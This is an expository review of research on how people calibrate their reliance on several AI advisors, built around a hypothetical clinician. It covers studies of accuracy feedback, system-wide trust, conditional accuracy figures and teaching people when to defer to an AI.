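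Sieck and Arkes suspected that people neglect such aids because they overrate their own judgment. In three experiments, participants played lawyers who had to predict whether potential jurors supported letting terminally ill patients end their lives. The jurors were real survey respondents, and participants saw five facts about each one, such as age and how often the person attended religious services. They could also click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction. Participants read that the equation had been right for 77% of the people used to build it and might do slightly worse on new ones. On new cases it was right 74% of the time, compared with 70% for predictions based on the best single fact.

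The first experiment tested outcome feedback with 114 students. Participants judged 120 jurors, with only some participants learning the correct answers, and then judged another 60 without feedback. In the second round, participants without the equation were right 61% to 62% of the time, and those with it were right 65% of the time. Learning the answers made no reliable difference to accuracy, overconfidence or use of the equation. Participants who had learned the answers looked at the equation's prediction for 30% of jurors, compared with 43% for the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

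In the second experiment, all 148 paid participants received outcomes during the first round. Some also saw bar graphs comparing their average confidence with their accuracy, with separate graphs for jurors on whom they had agreed with the equation and jurors on whom they had disagreed. These graphs had no detectable effect. Other participants had to reflect at regular intervals on whether they were right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. This made them look at the equation more often in the second round, but it didn't reduce their overconfidence or clearly raise their share of correct predictions.

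The third experiment used a more demanding version of the calibration feedback. After judging 60 jurors, some of the 75 students saw graphs of their confidence and accuracy. They then had to enter both figures from memory, along with how far and in which direction they should adjust their confidence. They could continue only when their answers were correct. In the next round, when the equation became available, they used it more.

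| | No feedback | Demanding calibration feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the equation's prediction | 48% of jurors | 68% |
| Gave the same answer as the equation | 78% | 87% |
| Were right | 64% | 68% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 10 points | 6 points |

This improvement is real but modest, and the students probably would have done better by following the equation every time. The experiment doesn't show that the memory questions were essential, because it compared the demanding feedback with no feedback instead of the plain graphs, and its procedure also differed from the second experiment's.

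Information about the students themselves added nothing in the baseball experiments, but it helped in the juror task, apparently only because students there had something better to rely on. They already had task information, the equation's 77% accuracy, but to choose between the equation and themselves, they also needed to know how accurate they were. In a separate check without the equation, the calibration feedback lowered people's confidence but left their accuracy almost unchanged.

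Across the three experiments, participants estimated afterwards that they had been right between 45% and 61% of the time when they disagreed with the equation. The true figures were between 20% and 30%. Participants in the second experiment saw graphs of exactly this kind of information, but the graphs changed little. If the clinician knew that she was right on only a quarter of the scans where she overruled all three systems, she might hesitate to do so again, but she might have to work with the number for it to have any effect, for example by estimating it before she sees it.

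She needs this figure only when she considers overruling the systems. When she chooses between A and B on a scan she can't read, her own accuracy matters little, and she lacks task information about A and B.

### When feedback does harm

Feedback doesn't always help. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 estimates of how telling people about their performance affects it, based on 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, which would put a typical person with feedback ahead of about 66% of people without it. But in more than a third of the estimates, feedback made performance worse. Neither chance nor the difference between praise and criticism could explain this.

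Kluger and DeNisi propose that feedback works by directing attention to the details of the task, to how hard the person is trying, or to the person's view of herself. They found that feedback tended to help less as attention moved from the task toward the self, though other features of the task also mattered in ways they could not fully explain.

This theory supports giving overseers task information about the advisors. Feedback such as "B misses a third of the urgent scans from the older machine" directs a clinician's attention to her next decision. If she is told instead that she ranks 14th of 20 clinicians in her use of AI advice, her attention shifts to her standing among colleagues, and she might defend her record or agree with the systems for the sake of her ranking. The calibration feedback in the juror task was also about the participants themselves, but it ended with a specific correction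 to their confidence, which may be why it helped.

Most of the research that Kluger and DeNisi reviewed did not involve lens-model feedback, so their figure of more than a third does not estimate how often a track record of AI advisors would do harm. It is still a good reason to test a summary before introducing it, because a plausible summary can make decisions worse. Sieck and Arkes suggest raising people's confidence in the equation instead of lowering their confidence in themselves, which would avoid drawing attention to the self. For example, people might write down why the equation is useful. With several AI systems, the exercise would have to concern a particular system or rule, since greater confidence in all three would not help the clinician decide between them.

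### Several AI systems at once

None of these experiments gave people task information about several modern AI systems and compared their decisions with a majority vote. The baseball task is the closest to using several advisors, because the students had to combine several cues, while the aircraft aid is the most like a modern AI system. An experiment with A, B and C would have to ask people to combine several aids of that kind.

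Task information would also have to describe the advisors jointly, because they can share errors. If C always repeats B, for example, the two together should get about 42% of the weight instead of 59%. The baseball experiments don't show whether people can use a joint description as easily as a list of separate weights.

It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. The students in the baseball experiments received their feedback and made their second set of predictions in the same session. The clinician might read a summary in January and not need it until March, for one of the few scans on which the systems disagree. By then, an update to B may have changed its errors. The relation between runs and wins in baseball is far more stable, so those experiments could not show whether people keep applying task information after it stops being true.

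Language models also give reasons for their answers, which complicates the measurement. If A answers yes and describes a faint shadow near the skull, the description is another cue, and it may sway the clinician more than A's record does. The lens model can include this cue only if researchers can score such reasons across many scans. Until then, they can measure how much weight she gives to A's answers, but not how much of that weight comes from A's record and how much from a persuasive explanation.

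## Telling overseers each advisor's accuracy

The shortest record of A, B and C is one accuracy figure each, here 80%, 75% and 75%. A hospital can print these figures beside the recommendations, and the clinician can read them quickly, but she still has to work out how to use them. If the three advisors err independently, a simple majority vote is still the best rule, so the figures shouldn't change her decision. They will do harm if she sees 80% and follows A every time. Accuracy figures are more useful when one advisor is much better or worse than the others, or when the clinician's own estimate of an advisor's accuracy is badly wrong.

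### How people turn accuracy into weights

Evidence from before today's AI systems suggests that people can weight several advisors by their records. In the two experiments of *The effects of asymmetry among advisors on the aggregation of their opinions* (2003), people received forecasts of an event's probability from several advisors, who differed in how much relevant information they had and how accurate their earlier forecasts had been. People's final estimates behaved like weighted averages of the forecasts, and the weights responded to both differences.

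This is encouraging, but a clinician who averages the advisors' probabilities will still be too cautious when independent, well-calibrated advisors agree, however well she weights them. The weights matter when the advisors disagree, but weighting by accuracy barely changes the average if the advisors are similarly accurate. On the example scan, weighting the three stated probabilities in proportion to the advisors' accuracies raises the average only from 55% to 56%.

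The same experiments supported a prediction that people are more confident in their final estimate when their advisors are more unequal. For A, B and C, any extra confidence would be unjustified, because a majority vote of three independent advisors who each had the panel's average accuracy of 76.7% would be right just as often, to within a tenth of a percentage point.

Telling people one advisor's accuracy may also change how they use the others. In *Intuitive numerical prediction*, Birnbaum (1976) trained people to predict a number from each of two cues separately, then asked them to predict it from both together. The better one cue was as a predictor, the less the other affected people's predictions. The study used cues rather than advisors, but a clinician who learns that A is excellent might likewise give B less weight, although nothing about B has changed. That would often be sensible,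 because a more precise A should get a larger share of the best weighted average. News that A is poor should likewise raise B's share, but in many experiments with automated aids, it has lowered people's trust in B.

### Accuracy figures for AI systems

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested what happens when people learn a single AI's accuracy. Participants read transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. They guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guess for each one and could keep their own answer or switch to the AI's. The researchers mixed right and wrong guesses from GPT-4 to create advisors that were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

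The table's second column uses the log-odds formula for questions with three possible answers. The other two columns compare participants' final answers with their first guesses.

| AI's accuracy | Best weight | Accuracy hidden | Accuracy shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.69 | Worse | No longer worse |
| 40% | 0.29 | No reliable change | No improvement |
| 60% | 1.10 | Better | Better |

A negative weight means the AI's choice is evidence against that contestant. Participants couldn't act on this, because they could only keep their answer or adopt the AI's. The best they could do with the worst advisor was ignore it. Showing its accuracy prevented the damage it otherwise did.

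Showing people the best advisor's accuracy made little difference to how much they relied on it. Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how good they expected the AI to be, and concluded that people relied too much on the weaker advisors because they expected too much of them. The best advisor roughly met expectations, so people learned little from its accuracy figure. This suggests that a clinician who assumes all three of her systems are decent would gain most from learning that one is weak.

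In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave participants ten rounds in which they could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. One of the three tasks was to spot deceptive hotel reviews. The proportion of low-quality systems among the ten varied between groups. Each system had an accuracy score and a data quality score, which represented how well its performance would carry over to new cases. Some participants saw neither score, and some saw only the accuracy score.

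Without scores, people delegated too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only slightly over the rounds. With accuracy scores, they usually avoided bad systems. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling of the number of bad systems, though it shrank when bad systems made up most of the pool. A low score reliably identified a bad system, but bad systems could also score high. A hospital faces the same problem if B's 75% comes from another hospital's scans.

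The accuracy scores helped people choose among the AIs but did not change how often they delegated. Another group saw both scores in a pool with many bad systems. These participants avoided the bad systems but delegated only about 58% of their decisions, although the systems they could identify as good were right 90% of the time. They did around 20% worse than they would have by delegating every decision. Students in Sieck and Arkes's juror experiments also relied too little on a statistical equation whose accuracy they knew.

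This is some of the closest evidence on choosing among AI advisors by their accuracy. But participants picked a system before seeing any answers, so they never had to settle a disagreement. The clinician sees one yes and two noes, and might find it harder to keep following the accuracy figures when A's answer looks wrong to her.

### "80% correct" or "20% wrong"

A hospital can report A's record as 80% correct or 20% wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026) compared the two in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants classified images of fictitious tissue samples as showing a disease or not, first 60 with an AI's help and then 25 alone. The AI's errors were systematic: for some participants it erred only by reporting disease in healthy patients, and for others only by missing disease. In the first experiment, 64 people read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, 52 read that it was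 right 80% of the time, and 59 read nothing about its accuracy. Those who read about its errors were less inclined to follow its wrong suggestions. They also repeated its systematic error less when they later worked alone.

Such a bias would weaken the clinician's own reading, which she needs most when A, B and C are all wrong. If she has learned from B to overlook faint bleeds, she is likely to miss them on the same scans that B does.

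The evidence on wording is mixed, though. Vicente and Matute cite experiments by Kim and Song in which people trusted an AI less, and accepted fewer of its recommendations, when they were given a figure in either wording than when they were given none. Kim and Song found no difference between the two wordings. An earlier experiment by Lacson and colleagues, with a simple diagnostic aid, found that the wording affected how people used the aid.

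With several advisors, error rates may also make differences between good advisors easier to see, though none of these experiments tested this. An advisor that is right 98% of the time looks almost as good as one that is right 99% of the time, but it is wrong twice as often. The log-odds weights reflect this difference, at 3.9 and 4.6. A hospital should use the same wording for every advisor, because describing A as "80% correct" and B as "25% wrong" could exaggerate a small difference.

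Vicente and Matute also tested a general warning that AI systems can make errors and be biased. In a second experiment, with 198 people, the warning reduced how much of the AI's bias they acquired. A third, with 243 people, added a group that received the warning but worked without the AI. The warning again gave some protection, but people with the AI still made more errors than those without it. The task was easy to do unaided, so a flawed AI could add little. A clinician who needs help might benefit more from advice, and so lose more by rejecting it.

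A general warning also does not identify which advisor to doubt. If it makes the clinician equally wary of A, B and C, she will rely more on her own reading, but she will be no better at choosing between A's yes and the noes from B and C.

### System-wide trust

Separate accuracy figures for each aid are useful only if people judge each aid separately. Under system-wide trust, people treat several aids as one unit, so one aid's failures lower their trust in the others. The alternative is component-specific trust, in which an aid's failures lower trust only in that aid.

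Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. People behaved as if they had formed a single estimate of reliability from their experience with both aids.

With only two aids, the worse one made up half of the system, and participants also had a demanding tracking task. Later experiments changed both features. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that Rice and Geels used four gauges and a single task in 2010, and that distrust still spread. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) also used four gauges, with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable.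 Information and feedback about the aids improved overall performance, but how often people agreed with each aid still showed largely system-wide trust.

Rice and colleagues also describe an experiment with eight gauges, in which one aid that was only 70% reliable lowered trust in the rest. False alarms had a stronger effect than misses. That could mislead a clinician who uses the hypothetical systems X and Y. X's many false alarms might damage her trust in the whole panel more than Y's misses would, although Y does more harm.

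The harm from merging the advisors' track records depends on how much their accuracy differs. A clinician who merges the three records will treat the advisors as equals and follow the majority. If B and C are each 75% accurate, she loses nothing by doing this when A is 80% accurate, but about three percentage points of accuracy when A is 95% accurate. Distrusting all three systems as a group can also make her overrule them too readily, which can lower her accuracy however accurate they are.

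### When distrust should spread

It is sometimes reasonable for distrust to spread from a failed device to others. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people to imagine a flight. Those who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake reported less trust in the masks, and also in the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video monitor. In a second survey, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and a faulty fuel warning light had a similar effect on trust in the car's other systems. People who said they felt more negative about failing automation lost more trust in the devices that had not failed, and these feelings explained about a fifth of the variation.

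Some loss of trust in the other devices was reasonable, though Rice and colleagues treat the failed device as unrelated to them. An airline that neglects its oxygen masks may neglect other things too, and participants knew nothing else about the aircraft.

The same is true of AI advisors that share a cause of error. If B and C run on the same underlying model, a mistake by B is evidence about C. Merging can also be reasonable when records are short, because the best estimate of a new advisor's accuracy is then close to the panel's average. People are clearly wrong to distrust the other advisors only when they have good evidence that those advisors are reliable.

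### Four drones, one of them faulty

*Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) comes closer to that test. Participants supervised four simulated drones with automated systems that labeled targets as friendly or enemy, and they could check the image before deciding whether a label was right. When one drone was inaccurate and participants received performance information, the participants were less accurate, checked labels more often and for longer, and rated the other three drones as less trustworthy, even though those three were always right.

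This does not show that the information caused the damage, because the comparison group also received performance information, about four drones that were all perfect. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) reprints results that make this clear, from an experiment with the same design and about 160 participants. In half of the groups, one drone was right only 70% of the time, and in the other half all four were perfect. Within each half, some participants received performance information and others did not.

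| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Informed people with one faulty drone, against informed people with none | Trusted the three perfect drones less, and checked them more often and for longer |
| Informed people with one faulty drone, against uninformed people with one faulty drone | Made more accurate decisions |
| The faulty drone against the three perfect ones, among informed people | Trusted the faulty one much less and checked it more |
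| Uninformed people with one faulty drone, against uninformed people with none | No reliable difference in trust or in how often they checked |

The information helped people single out the faulty drone and make better decisions, though they still did not separate it completely from the others. People who lacked the information did not noticeably adjust their trust or their checking to the faulty drone. Having a faulty drone lowered accuracy only for that drone, but system-wide trust led people to check the other three needlessly. In a hospital, needless checking would take up a clinician's time but need not cause her to miss an urgent scan.

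De Visser and colleagues then tried to reduce the spread by combining performance feedback with training on practice scenarios. They report that people who received both came closest to the ideal in how often they checked and how quickly they responded. Feedback alone had left some system-wide trust in place. The training is a promising addition to an accuracy figure, though even the best of the tested conditions may not have removed the problem.

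### Do these results carry over to AI products?

The size of the effect in these experiments is a poor guide to what would happen with A, B and C. Each gauge aid monitored its own gauge and each drone labeled its own targets, so the aids never gave conflicting answers about the same thing. The clinician's systems, however, all read the same scan. If A flags a scan as urgent, B and C do not, and it turns out to be urgent, that outcome counts in A's favor and against the other two, which makes it hard for the clinician to remember it as a failure of "the AI".

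Gor and colleagues' quiz tournaments support this view, since teams muted individual agents whose recent accuracy was poor. But those agents differed widely in accuracy, so they were fairly easy to tell apart, and the tournaments didn't test whether one agent's mistakes lowered trust in the other.

Experience may also help. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) cites early experiments by Lee and Moray with a simulated pasteurization plant. One of the plant's three automated subsystems sometimes failed, and people's trust in it changed independently of their trust in the others. These experiments were among the few to run over several days. Most experiments on system-wide trust have used novices for a short session, often under time pressure or with a second task. A clinician who has used the same three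 systems for a year has more experience than those novices, although she may be just as hurried.

Other features of AI products could encourage system-wide trust. A workspace that shows three answers side by side, in the same typeface and under one heading, looks like one system. People may also have strong feelings about AI in general, and the surveys by Rice and colleagues suggest that these feelings matter. Robots in a swarm coordinate with their neighbors and are even harder to tell apart. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024) found that people were less willing to rely on a swarm when more of its robots were impaired, even after accounting for how well the swarm performed. Distrust of one AI advisor could therefore plausibly spread in part to the others, but the complete merging that Keller and Rice describe seems unlikely.

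### Keeping the records apart

Making the aids look different may not be enough to keep trust from spreading between them. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and colleagues in which four drones either looked alike or differed in color, wing shape and size. Trust spread in both cases.

Lopez and colleagues varied the assistants' voices instead. They asked 82 students to set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through an automated assistant. Half of the students heard one voice for all four rooms, while the other half had an assistant with its own name and voice in each room. The automation worked perfectly in every room for the first 12 rounds, but in the next 48 it succeeded only 60% of the time in the living room. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

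| | Before the failures | After the failures |
|---|---|---|
| One voice: living room | 47 | 21 |
| One voice: other three rooms | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices: living room | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices: other three rooms | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, trust fell only for the living room, and the small change for the other rooms could be due to chance. With one voice, trust in the other rooms rose. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust, because the living room's failures seemed to affect opinions of the other rooms. But those rooms had just worked perfectly for another 48 rounds, which was a good reason to trust them more. If that explains the rise, the students who heard one voice judged the reliable rooms more accurately than those who heard four. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because it had no group in which all the rooms kept working.

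The number of voices also had no reliable effect on what students did. Both groups used the automation less in the living room after it began to fail. Trust ratings alone are therefore weak evidence that a display improves decisions.

A sensible starting point for the clinician's screen is to give each system its own name and fixed position, and to show its accuracy beside its answer. A pooled figure such as "AI accuracy: 77%" would merge the systems' records. When B makes a serious mistake, the notice should name B and report how A and C did on the same scan, so that she updates a separate record for each system. A short training session could include practice scans on which one system fails and the others are right, much as the drone researchers did. Nobody has tested this combination with several AI products.

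The display should also show real connections between the systems. If B and C share an underlying model, the clinician needs to know that a fault in one probably affects the other. Otherwise, different names and colors would make two copies of the same opinion look like independent advice.

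## Records broken down by kind of case

If the clinician has only one accuracy figure for each advisor, she has no reason to follow A on some scans and B on others. To choose case by case, she needs conditional accuracy, which is how often each advisor is right on a particular kind of case. Suppose the hospital splits its log by patient age and finds these figures for A and B.

| | Adults (80% of scans) | Children (20% of scans) | All scans |
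|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A for adults, B for children | 95% | 80% | 92% |

With only the overall scores, she would follow A every time and be right on 88% of scans. The breakdown lets her switch to B for children and be right on 92%, because B is 20 points more accurate on children's scans, which make up a fifth of the total. She gains only because B is better than A on one kind of scan. If A were 85% accurate on children's scans, it would be better than B on both kinds, and the breakdown would not change whom she followed.

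Figures for each kind of scan also transfer better between hospitals than overall scores do. At a hospital where more than 43% of scans are of children, B would have the higher overall score, even if both systems performed exactly as they do here on each kind of scan.

A third advisor can make the breakdown much less valuable. Suppose C is also 80% accurate on both kinds of scan, and all three advisors err independently within each kind. A plain majority vote, which needs no track record, is then right on 92.2% of scans. Following A on adults and the majority on children, the best use of the breakdown, raises this only to 92.6%. But if C always repeats B, the majority vote is right on 80% of scans, while switching between A and B still reaches 92%.

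The clinician must also be able to tell which kind of scan she has before she knows the correct answer. Age is easy to check, but a group such as "scans with faint bleeds" is much less useful because she may not know that there is a bleed. If she sorted a quarter of the scans into the wrong group, switching between A and B would be no better than always following A.

### Behavior descriptions

A behavior description is a short statement of how well an AI performs on a named kind of case. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, ran the first full test of such descriptions, with 225 online workers and one simulated AI. Each worker labeled 30 items in one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone and some saw the AI's answers. Others saw the AI's answers and,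 for items in two groups where the AI was weak, its accuracy on that group. In the review task, these groups were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five in one weak group and one of five in the other.

People who saw the AI's answers with descriptions were more accurate than people working alone on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images. People who saw only the AI's answers were not reliably better than people working alone on any task. The more relevant comparison is between the two groups that had the AI. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly on any task, which is unsurprising with about 25 people in each condition.

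Cabrera and colleagues identify two ways the descriptions helped. First, people could spot the AI's failures. The AI often confused two species of woodpecker that people could tell apart on their own. People who saw only its answers tended to accept the wrong ones, while those who also saw the description did about as well as people working alone. Second, people relied more on the AI for the ordinary items, where it was strong, perhaps because knowing where it failed made it seem more dependable elsewhere. The second effect appeared more consistently across tasks, but it too is uncertain, because accuracy on the ordinary items did not differ significantly between people with and without descriptions.

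The satellite task left little room for improvement, since people were already right about 90% of the time and corrected the AI without prompting. In the review task, the descriptions did not improve accuracy on the weak groups. People learned that the AI was probably wrong about a review, but apparently did not know what to do about it. The question was yes/no, so they could have reversed the AI's answer. Doing that on both weak groups and following the AI on ordinary reviews would have produced 26 right answers out of 30, compared with 22 for following it throughout.

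This supports one of Cabrera and colleagues' design principles, that a description should help people decide what to do instead. They also recommend keeping descriptions simple and limiting them to failures that are common or serious. A clinician with several advisors can more easily act on a description. If she is warned that B does poorly on children's scans and knows that A is good at them, she can rely on A for those scans.

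The experiment may have exaggerated the benefit, because everyone who used the AI read that it was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of the 30 items. The descriptions therefore partly corrected a misleading overall figure, and they might help less when that figure is accurate.

### Teaching people when to rely on an AI

Cabrera and colleagues put each description beside the item it applied to. Another approach is to teach people an AI's strengths and weaknesses before they start work. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) developed a way to choose examples for this training. They assume that people judge a new case by recalling similar ones, and fall back on their existing habits when they recall none. Their method adds one example at a time, choosing the one that would most improve decisions on similar cases.

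In the experiment, 50 people each studied nine example questions about short passages. They answered each one, learned whether they and the AI were right, and saw two contrasting examples and some typical words from similar passages. They then wrote a rule about when to rely on the AI. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others, so a good rule would be something like "the AI is good at music".

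Participants then faced 15 new questions without feedback. They could answer each question themselves or hand it to the AI, but they could not see the AI's answer first. They scored 58.2 out of 100 on a measure of how closely their answers matched the correct ones. A comparison group that received no teaching scored 57.6, so there was no clear overall gain. But the comparison group had the advantage of being able to see the AI's answer before deciding.

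Half of the participants wrote down the right lessons, and they scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other half. The lessons may not have caused the difference, since careful readers might do better on both parts. Even people with the right lessons often failed to apply them. When they handed questions to the AI, they scored only 53.4, although they would have scored close to 100 on those questions if they had followed their own rules perfectly. Forgetting was probably not the main problem, because their rules stayed on the screen.

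*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-step method for having a computer write the rules instead.

1. It collects people's answers with and without the AI, to learn where they rely on it too much or too little.
2. It represents each case as a point, with similar cases close together, and searches for regions where a different habit would most improve decisions. Each region must contain at least a minimum and at most a maximum share of the cases, and enough of them must call for the same action.
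3. A language model describes each region from 15 examples inside it and five outside. The program then looks for cases that fit the description badly, and the language model revises it.

In one illustration, the first description of a group of road images mentioned highways at night in various weather. The revised description added that the roads were uncongested, which distinguished them from busy city streets.

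The researchers tested the rules on two tasks, with about 50 people in most conditions. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred images and learned about ten regions. In the other, they answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a long-outdated language model, and learned about seven regions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
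|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Person with AI and a recommendation on each case | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Person with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9 | 73.7 |

The lessons produced a statistically significant gain on traffic lights, from 77.2% to 82.6%, but none on exam questions. Telling people in each case whether to rely on the AI did not reliably help on either task and may have hurt on exam questions.

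The difference between the tasks makes sense. People and the AI were about equally good at finding traffic lights, so it was useful to know which of them to trust on which images. On exam questions, the AI was 20 points better than people, so there was less to gain from learning when to ignore it. Some of the exam regions were also hard to recognize. One description listed algebra, biology, public relations and statistics, which would not help a person identify the next question from that region.

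Everyone who had the AI in the traffic-light study had already read a summary of its accuracy, overall and on unusual subgroups, so the lessons provided a benefit beyond that of the written figures. But Mozannar and colleagues also tested simpler lessons, which used examples from another method and didn't describe the regions. Participants who took those lessons scored 80.4%, so practice with examples may account for part of the gain.

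### Accuracy on similar cases

A computer can also find the relevant group for each case and show the AI's accuracy on that group alone. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested this with 272 people, who judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. The AI was right on 80% of the cases. The researchers trained a decision tree, a series of simple questions about each person, to predict where the AI would be wrong. Each end point of the tree formed a group of similar people, and participants in one condition saw the AI's accuracy for the group each Californian belonged to, beside its overall 80%.

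The AI made eight errors on the 40 cases. The group figure served as a warning for four of these errors, where it was below 80%, and gave false reassurance for the other four, where it was above 80%. The researchers applied the same division to a condition that showed the AI's confidence. The last three columns of the table compare the odds that people followed the AI with the odds for people who saw only its predictions. An asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance.

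| What people saw | Correct answers | AI right | AI wrong, false reassurance | AI wrong, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Predictions only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predictions and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.3* | 1.4* |
| Predictions and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Predictions, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

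People followed the AI more when the group figure was high and less when it was low, whether or not the figure was a good guide. Only the last two conditions were significantly more accurate than working without the AI. People were 2.5 points more accurate with the group figures than with predictions alone, but that difference could be due to chance, and they were no more accurate than people shown the AI's confidence.

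The benefit therefore depends on how often the figure gives a useful warning, and the researchers set this at half of the AI's errors. Their tree correctly judged whether the AI had made an error only 66% of the time. They had also trained the tree and the AI on data from the same people. The AI was 90% accurate on those people and 80% accurate on new ones, and an AI's errors on familiar cases may differ from its errors on new ones. Mozannar and colleagues warn researchers to measure an AI's performance on cases it was not trained on. A hospital should do the same when it calculates B's accuracy on children's scans.

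When there are several advisors, group accuracy has an advantage over confidence because the hospital can calculate it the same way for A, B and C. Their confidence scores may not be comparable.

### Impressions that carry over between tasks

A breakdown by kind of case is useful only if people judge each advisor separately on each kind. If the clinician sees B fail on children's scans, she may also doubt it on adults' scans, where it might be excellent. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people make this mistake. Under choice independence, an AI's performance on one task should not affect whether people use it for an unrelated task.

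The 611 participants played farmers who had to predict how much water two fictional crops needed. The predictions were easy for one crop, because participants received a hint about which weather measurements mattered, and hard for the other. After studying examples and practicing with feedback, participants made ten predictions for each crop and could hand any of them to an AI.

For some participants, the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops. For others, it was just as good on the easy crop but made large errors on the hard one. The second group handed over fewer of their easy predictions to the AI, 35% instead of 46% in one version of the experiment and 41% instead of 52% in another. This made their predictions less accurate, because participants' own errors on the easy crop were about three times as large as the AI's.

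The carry-over happened even though participants had seen a separate record for each crop, with tables and graphs of the AI's past errors, and could reopen it during practice. Separate records may therefore not be enough to stop errors on one crop from affecting how people view the AI on the other. The carry-over could also increase reliance, since people were sometimes more willing to use the AI for the hard crop when it erred on the easy one.

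*Mind the Gap!* (2025) points out that evidence on choice independence in the use of AI came from only a few abstract decision tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) used more familiar tasks. They had 240 people use one simulated AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images. The AI was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on these tasks. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in varying order. After every round, they learned the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

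People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a mistake. That seems too strict, because a new user has some reason to expect an AI that does well on one task to do well on another. The researchers also scripted the tasks so that this expectation would mislead people.

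Participants also adjusted their estimates after each round only about half as far as probability theory would require, given their starting beliefs. A wrong first impression can therefore last for much of a short task. Biswas and colleagues recommend showing people how reliable the AI is on each kind of task, but they did not test this.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether failures on easy cases are especially likely to damage trust. The 577 participants watched an AI draw ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward for each success.

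Average bids fell from $0.27 after one failure to $0.21 after five. People who saw failures on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who saw failures on hard ones bid $0.25, a difference that could be due to chance. The one exception was among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, where those who saw five failures on easy diagrams bid less than those who saw five on hard ones.

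This suggests that a hospital can report B's surprising failures without driving most clinicians away from it. Anthis and colleagues propose that people can accept an AI whose strengths differ from a human's if they can see the pattern clearly. In their experiment, both patterns were fairly easy to notice. Clinicians need to be more cautious about B on the specific kinds of case it gets wrong, but the experiment mainly compared average bids, which do not show whether people became more cautious about the specific kind of diagram on which the AI had failed.

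The carry-over experiments seem to conflict with Cabrera and colleagues' finding that people relied more on an AI for ordinary items when they knew where it was weak. Timing may explain the difference. The farmers had to remember the AI's record for each crop when they decided, whereas Cabrera and colleagues' participants saw a mark on each item where the AI was weak, so they could infer that it was more likely to be right on unmarked items. No experiment has compared the two arrangements directly.

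### How finely to divide the record

Smaller groups can reveal differences that larger ones hide. The studies used very different numbers of groups.

| Study | Groups | How people used them |
|---|---|---|
| Cabrera and colleagues | 2 weak groups | Saw the AI's accuracy beside each affected item |
| Mozannar and colleagues, 2021 | 9 examples from 11 topics | Wrote their own rules and could reread them |
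| Mozannar and colleagues, 2023 | 10 regions for traffic lights, 7 for exam questions | Learned them before starting |
| Behzad and colleagues | 259 end points in the full tree | Saw one figure per case |
| Erlei and colleagues | 2 crops | Studied a separate record for each |
| Biswas and colleagues | 3 tasks | Learned from outcomes |

These numbers do not show which level of detail is best, because the studies also differed in the task, the AI and how people received the information. None of them varied only the number of groups.

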